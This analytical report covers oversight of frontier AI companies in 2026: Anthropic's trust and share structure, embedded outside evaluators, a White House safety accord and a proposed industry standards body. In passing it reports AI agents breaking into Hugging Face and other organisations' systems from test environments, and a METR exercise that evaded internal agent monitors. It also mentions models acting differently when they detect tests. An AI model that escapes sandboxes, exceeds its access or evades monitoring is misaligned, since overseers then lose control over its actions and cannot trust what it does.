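Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They made a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, responsible for protecting the company's mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust owns a special share that earns no money but lets it elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the trust would gain this power over time.

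Just before Anthropic's stock-market filing, the trust had the right to choose most of the company's directors but did not have a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous loops (2026), lists seven board seats. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, and investors had elected one director. The trust was entitled to the other four seats, but one had been empty since May. That left three directors on each side, with the chief executive holding the casting vote in a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote him while the seat was empty.

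Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the five classes of stock in the filing. A company owned by seven of the founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the board seats that the trust does not fill. The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9%, however many Anthropic sells. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that co-founder Ben Mann is not one of the seven.

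The founders' control ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days, so three people could keep a majority of the votes for decades. If the remaining founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote, their votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. A serious disagreement about safety could therefore leave the decision to investors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders' share has gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

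The trust's own share has no expiry date, but other people can change the trust's powers. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could do this without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders might overrule the trust. The trust agreement was still secret in early October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees now have their own class of stock, which votes on certain protections. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust needs the employees' support to be safe from the founders.

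Accounts of what the trustees can block also differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article from the week before the filing, describes a trust that can block important decisions under undisclosed terms. The filing describes narrower powers and, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But to stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them.

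A trustee who wanted to do this would need to understand the model. In October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

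Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules do not require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent, and Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on it. She therefore helps nominate directors who will supervise her. There is no public record of the trust or the safety committee overruling management, whereas OpenAI's committee has formally imposed delays at least twice.

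### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google, Meta and SpaceX have not announced a comparable board committee or trust, one that must put public safety ahead of shareholders and can stop a release. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a little over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026. These four men can therefore choose their companies' boards, and they are the people a safety-minded board would most need to restrain.

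Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have safety staff. Google DeepMind's internal councils review models, but their members work for the company. Meta's Oversight Board is independent, but it rules on posts and accounts and has no power over AI model releases. xAI was once a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status in 2024. All three companies have since promised the White House to form internal safety teams by the end of 2026.

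Google has twice come close to stronger oversight of its AI work. In 2019 it announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it nine days later, after employees objected to one member. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a legal structure with more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

Ordinary directors still have some duty to watch for danger. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors after the 737 MAX crashes, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case later settled for $237.5 million. But the duty exists to protect the company and its shareholders, and does not require directors to give up profit to protect the public. Directors can meet it by making an honest effort to monitor the risk.

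### Employees who resign

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models do what people intend, judged current models to be low-risk. His personal estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade was nonetheless above 10%.

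By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

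People who resign from these companies usually give up a great deal of money, so their warnings are probably sincere, though not necessarily correct. Coxon's former job adds little to a forecast of extinction, which outsiders can judge on its reasoning. Robinson's complaint carries more weight because he had seen from the inside how OpenAI reports on safety, but outsiders cannot check a verdict like "broken". A dated claim is more useful because an investigator can compare it with the company's records. One example is the claim that OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity on 27 June and let the test continue.

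Two resignations are also weak evidence of what thousands of other employees think, since contented staff rarely make announcements. Confidentiality agreements can keep those who leave from giving details. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away departing employees' shares if they did not promise not to criticise the company. A complaint about culture also does not establish whether the directors had heard it or how they responded.

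Following Bengio's advice would weaken board oversight. A part-time board committee relies on employees to bring it bad news, and it will hear less if the most worried ones leave. But their presence may lend respectability to a company that ignores them, which is a reason to go. The 2023 revolt suggests a third option. It succeeded because nearly everyone threatened to leave at once, while people who resign one at a time are easier to replace. Safety researchers who jointly threatened to leave over a particular release might have more influence than if they stayed quietly or left separately.

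### Slowing a company that wants to go faster

The OpenAI cases suggest that whether a board gets its way depends heavily on how much it asks for. Few people will change jobs because a committee delays a model by a few weeks, so *q* in the earlier calculation is close to zero and the delay holds. Staff and investors have much more reason to resist if the board dismisses a popular chief executive or stops a profitable model indefinitely. A short delay may be enough if engineers can fix the fault, but it would not be enough if a model were too dangerous to release at all. Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust is known to have faced the second case.

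Anthropic's structure deals with one source of pressure, since public investors cannot vote the directors out, but it protects management from investors more than it restrains management. Each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the November offer price, but has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company's central plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which suppliers will expect it to pay even if the trustees decide that the company should slow down.

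Employees could oppose or support a pause. Anthropic's IPO gave many of them shares they will eventually be able to sell, so a long pause that lowered the share price would cost them money. But some joined because of the company's promises about safety, and they might support a pause if the trustees explained their reasons. OpenAI's directors lost the chance to win this kind of support in 2023 because they explained almost nothing.

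An outside enforcer can help a board resist pressure from investors. If OpenAI's directors allowed a dangerous release to please investors, California could ask a court to hold the company to its memorandum. But the state would have to prove what the directors had considered, and the records are private. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's rights would survive the sale.

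## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so an outside check just before release would have come too late. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises, where the evaluators can examine unreleased models.

### What a test before release misses

OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023. It had these groups test GPT-5 for abilities such as hacking, deception and working alone for long periods. METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, complained in 2025 that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 model. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR also thought testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the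 risk.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by another evaluator, Apollo Research, gives three reasons why more time would not solve the whole problem. Some of the worst accidents could happen inside a company long before release, for example if a model tampered with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every place where staff use the model. And because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, records of its training and everyday use can be better evidence than test results. Apollo stands to gain from this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the Hugging Face break-in supports it.

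The first outside review of internal deployment at several companies came only in early 2026, with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The review covered four weeks. Participation was voluntary, and xAI did not take part.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

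In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, much like its employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started.

Anthropic gave the team's six members desks and company equipment, and they can use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk assessors can. Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

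Anthropic compares the METR team to resident bank examiners. American banking agencies assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. The examiners read loan files and internal reports, question managers, grade the bank and list the problems it has to fix. The law lets them examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a federal crime. If the bank ignores their findings, their agency can order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives.

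METR has none of these powers. It has access only because Anthropic agreed to it, and it cannot compel anyone to testify, order a repair or stop a training run. But unlike bank examiners, whose reports are confidential, METR can publish its findings, so it can at least embarrass a company that ignores it.

Strong powers don't guarantee good supervision either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

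### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman responded to Amodei's pledge by promising that evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access." On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own assignment.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; two public reports |
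| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

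The evaluators' announcements describe limits on their access. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The team will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* therefore states that the team's access is not comparable to an employee's.

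The ban on publishing those results keeps the public from seeing the information that is hardest to get any other way. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. The committee's part-time members will have a source of information outside the company, which they seem to have lacked in July.

Apollo's terms protect it against some kinds of censorship. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms, which says that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can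 disclose that it declined.

If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This will probably discourage employees with the most worrying information from reporting it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

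OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among seven principles the company announced in September. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke one of its own rules.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's staff. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that its client might buy has a conflict of interest, although Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour.

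### What evaluators have found

Most of the results so far come from METR's earlier, shorter visits. In spring 2026, METR reviewed two Anthropic reports on the risks from the company's models. One was about sabotage by a model. The other argued that using models to automate AI research posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes in response to both reviews, and METR published a second review of each report that took the changes into account. So outside criticism improved Anthropic's published reasoning, but there is no sign that it changed what the company did with the models.

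METR has also tested the software that monitors AI agents inside the companies for misbehaviour. One of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and evaded some of the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately. METR (2026) therefore judged that evading the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, though more capable models have since been released. METR's *Updates* list a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, which also found new weaknesses. An outsider who examined only released models could not have found the weaknesses at either company.

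After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let in two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They spent six days there and, Semafor reports, found about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work as well as the agents' messages to one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from what is noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. The public therefore did not have to rely on OpenAI alone for an account of what its agents had done. But the investigators came in after the harm and mostly studied a single week in July.

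METR's work at Anthropic in October better shows what deep access can achieve. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In private, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at a factor just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

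The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The public got these conclusions without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from METR's main report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report, a broader right than the one it described in October, and explained that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence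 it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the danger worse. But the same reason would also protect the company's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material was dangerous.

Neither company is publicly known to have delayed a release because of something an embedded evaluator found. Both slowed some of their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety, but this followed a series of incidents caused by their own models. METR's November findings did prompt calls outside Anthropic for new rules on using AI to build more powerful AI, according to NPR.

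### Can a guest check its host?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the writer SE Gyges answers "No," arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in the same research centre as some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with connections like these would have to give up the audit. That standard is fair for accounting, which has many thousands of qualified people, but few people can investigate a frontier model, and many of them know each other. Reassigning evaluators with the closest ties would help, as would a waiting period before an evaluator could take a job at the company. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

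The criticism that there are too few outside evaluators is harder to answer, because METR's website lists about 25 technical staff for all its work, which now includes projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Money is less of a problem. METR lives mainly on donations and takes none from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, apart from the computing, equipment and desks that OpenAI provides. Neither arrangement creates the usual conflict in which an auditor fears losing a client's fees. Donors can have biases too, and some of METR's donors support work on catastrophic risks from AI, which might tempt an evaluator to exaggerate those risks. But METR agreed that Anthropic's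 risk was low, which suggests that it has not exaggerated.

Evaluators' dependence on the company for access is a bigger worry than their dependence on it for money, because even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to return. Banks pay for their own supervision, but the fees are compulsory and a bank cannot choose a friendlier examiner. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement, so an evaluator such as METR has a reason to soften a harsh report.

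The evaluators' main defence is to publish the conditions they work under. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down, and METR discloses when redactions affect its conclusions. A company that expelled an evaluator after a critical report would also attract bad publicity, but Anthropic publicly dropped its pledge to pause development, so the fear of bad publicity does not always deter companies. In its November reviews, METR criticised its host over a threshold and a misleading phrase, but nobody knows what the evaluator or the company would do if a finding threatened a profitable launch.

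Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that auditors have no agreed standard to check a company against, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. On this view, heavy redaction does more damage in AI than in banking, where examiners apply accounting rules that outsiders can study.

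Letting in outsiders also creates security risks. In March 2026, thieves stole a key that METR used to run public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes no sensitive information leaked, and has since spent more on security. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the risk by having evaluators work on company equipment, but this lets the company see more of what the evaluators are doing.

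The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being asked to leave. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but those auditors, like METR, will depend on an agreement for their access.

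## Voluntary self-regulation: the White House Accord and a proposed industry standards body

METR's agreement with Anthropic binds only Anthropic, so it doesn't constrain less careful rivals. In autumn 2026, six American companies signed a common set of safety promises with President Trump, and three of them were reportedly planning an industry body to write shared rules.

### The accord of 29 September

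On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted the heads of the main American AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign, nor did any foreign developer.

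The meeting followed a series of accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had escaped from tests.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces much of the text, which calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company:

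- Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

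The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord acknowledges that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it contains no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing." He told reporters that the models were too complex for outsiders to get into easily. Amodei called the accord "a start." Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as finished.

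The promises address some of what went wrong before the Hugging Face break-in. A company that kept to the accord would monitor its models before release and have a team to notice when the monitoring was off. But OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the tests continue. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed other internal warnings months before the break-in. An internal team is little use if executives can ignore it, and the accord gives no outsider the power to step in when they do.

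OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators or would announce them within weeks, and both had board committees for safety. Google, Meta and SpaceX would have to change more to meet the accord, since they had announced no comparable committee. Even if members of such a committee were independent of management, they could lose their seats for displeasing the shareholders who control the board.

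### Deadlines without definitions

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates. By then SpaceX had taken over xAI and appeared in its place.

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| An internal safety team | End of December 2026 |
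| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A published roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

The promise to hold a board meeting is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold it. There is also no date by which an auditor must finish, publish anything or see a fault repaired. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract that day, even if the audit then took years.

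The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Another might agree with its auditor on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks, then let customers take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter entry rules, but nothing in the accord's text prevents either case. Both METR's team at Anthropic and a cybersecurity firm with a checklist might meet its requirements. Desai thinks the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and evidence.

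In 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others had already made voluntary commitments to President Biden, which covered outside testing and the protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and only 17% for protecting weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, but nobody had required them to report, so the public could not tell whether they had kept the commitments they said nothing about. The new deadlines are better in one respect, because anyone can check in January whether a company has published its roadmap.

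A company can sometimes be penalized for breaking a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order by deceiving users about their privacy. To act against a company over the accord, the FTC would have to show that the company's claims about it had misled consumers in a way that mattered to them. That would be easier if the company falsely claimed to have an auditor than if its controls fell short of "robust". Duball points out that Trump left the FTC out when he named the agencies that would tackle misuse of AI.

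The task force that agreed on the dates is made up of officials from the administration that negotiated the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's research chief in 2025; Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who took over the federal personnel office that year; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, also attended the December meeting. Trump opposes new federal AI legislation, so these officials have little reason to announce that the voluntary approach has failed.

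Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for advising on how government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's council of science advisers to assess the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' minimum standards are due.

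### The plan for a Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a stronger form of oversight on 14 July. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes his plan for a standards body to which companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

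That version stalled. In late September The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body without government oversight, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to the reports summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies hoped to launch the tentatively named Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and certify outside auditors, which could fill the gap Desai found in the accord. The reports did not describe any power to enforce these standards. The government's own reviews of unreleased models, under Executive Order 14409, are separate.

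Thirty days is short for a review compared with the four months that Apollo's team at OpenAI has. The standards body would also have to set rules for internal deployment to prevent accidents during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

### How FINRA works

Both plans are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, non-profit body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and with narrow exceptions, any brokerage that deals with the public must belong to it. Members pay for it through fees based on their income, staff and trading.

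FINRA writes rules, examines firms and tests the people who work for them. It cannot issue subpoenas, but it can require members to hand over records and answer questions, and it can bar those who refuse from the industry. It can also fine, suspend or expel a firm. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation over service outages and misleading information, among other failures.

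The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can change them, inspects its work, and hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished. William Douglas, who chaired the SEC when Congress created this system in 1938, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door.

Membership in FINRA's predecessor was voluntary at first, but the 1938 law gave brokers a strong reason to join by letting members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers in 1983. Hassabis's plan follows the same sequence from voluntary to compulsory, but for brokers the second step took an act of Congress.

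### Where the comparison breaks down

A company will obey an industry body if leaving would hurt it more than obeying. A broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, so it will put up with a large fine. A developer that left the Standards Authority could go on selling its models. Leaving would harm its reputation and perhaps lose it some customers, but a blocked launch might hurt it far more. Developers would have more reason to stay if insurers or government departments refused to deal with those that lacked the body's approval. Without pressure of this kind, the Authority could probably win small concessions, as OpenAI's safety committee has, but would struggle to stop an important release.

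The Authority's small membership could also weaken it. FINRA can lose any one member without much effect on its budget, but if three founders shared the Authority's costs equally, one resignation would remove a third of its income. FINRA can also fill a disciplinary panel with people from firms that have no stake in the case. At the Authority, the only other members might be the accused company's two main rivals, who would gain from a harsh decision but could expect the same treatment in return.

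A private body with compulsory powers would also need a public agency to oversee it, for constitutional reasons. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private organisation probably could not put a company out of business on its own authority.

Although membership is compulsory and an agency oversees it, FINRA has missed serious fraud. Its own 2009 review found that at least five sources had warned it between 2003 and 2005 about certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's companies. The fraud eventually reached about $7 billion. FINRA's staff had hesitated partly because they doubted they had authority over certificates from an offshore bank. A body that reviewed AI models only before release could similarly hesitate to act on a warning about a model that a company used internally.

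The Council on Foreign Relations article supports a body modelled on FINRA, but argues that its design should be settled before it opens. Funding is one problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the public lost trust in the ratings. FINRA addresses this risk by having more public than industry governors on its board, though public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest. The article proposes that only money from outside the industry should pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies pay for shared testing tools. This would keep companies from using their funding to weaken the standard, but an evaluator could still apply a good standard leniently. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary dues for funding evaluation, since no company could withhold it after a bad result.

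An AI standards body would also need the right to examine unreleased models, just as FINRA has a right to its members' records. Developers now decide for each release whether to give testers access, and testers have to sign confidentiality agreements. The body would need qualified testers too, most of whom work for the industry.

FINRA offers no close precedent for handling secrecy. A test that shows how a model could help someone build a weapon is dangerous information, and a body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that too much secrecy could turn the body into an unofficial branch of the intelligence services. But with too little scrutiny of dangerous abilities, an adversary could discover them first. The body could compromise by publishing whether a model met the standard while keeping the method classified.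 Outsiders would then have to trust the body's judgement, as they do now with the parts of METR's reports that Anthropic removed.

That trust would be harder to earn than in finance. An examiner can calculate from a broker's accounts whether it holds enough capital, but AI evaluators have no such settled measure. According to the article, allied governments would also be unlikely to accept an American body funded by American companies as the source of international standards.

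### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect triple damages. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business). They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

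The plaintiffs will need to allege more than similar speeches, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. But a standards body would have members, minutes and written rules, which would make an agreement much easier for a future plaintiff to prove. The dispute would then be about whether the agreement was reasonable.

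Courts usually give companies some room under antitrust law to set technical standards together. Sharing accident reports or using a common test for hacking ability would probably be defensible. An agreement to delay releases or limit training runs is legally much riskier because it restricts what the companies supply to customers, and safety may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids led to dangerous buildings. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a profession could not set that choice aside on the grounds that competition was unsafe.

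Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, since companies can share test methods under existing law but would take a serious legal risk by agreeing to pause together. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect a cartel. The largest developers might write standards that only they could afford to meet, or present a commercially convenient delay as a safety measure.

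But guidance would not stop a suit like the subscribers'. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but neither that statement nor a president's signature on an accord binds private plaintiffs. In the 1930s oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support prices and argued that federal officials had approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such approval gave them no immunity.

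Stockbrokers' organisations have had more protection from antitrust law because the SEC oversees them. In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix their members' commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those rates. By dropping federal oversight from their plan, the three AI companies gave up a possible legal protection as well as an enforcer. A law ordering every developer to delay a dangerous model would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement among themselves.

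## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has government backing, which the planned Standards Authority would lack. It employs some of the most experienced model testers outside the industry. But it too can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

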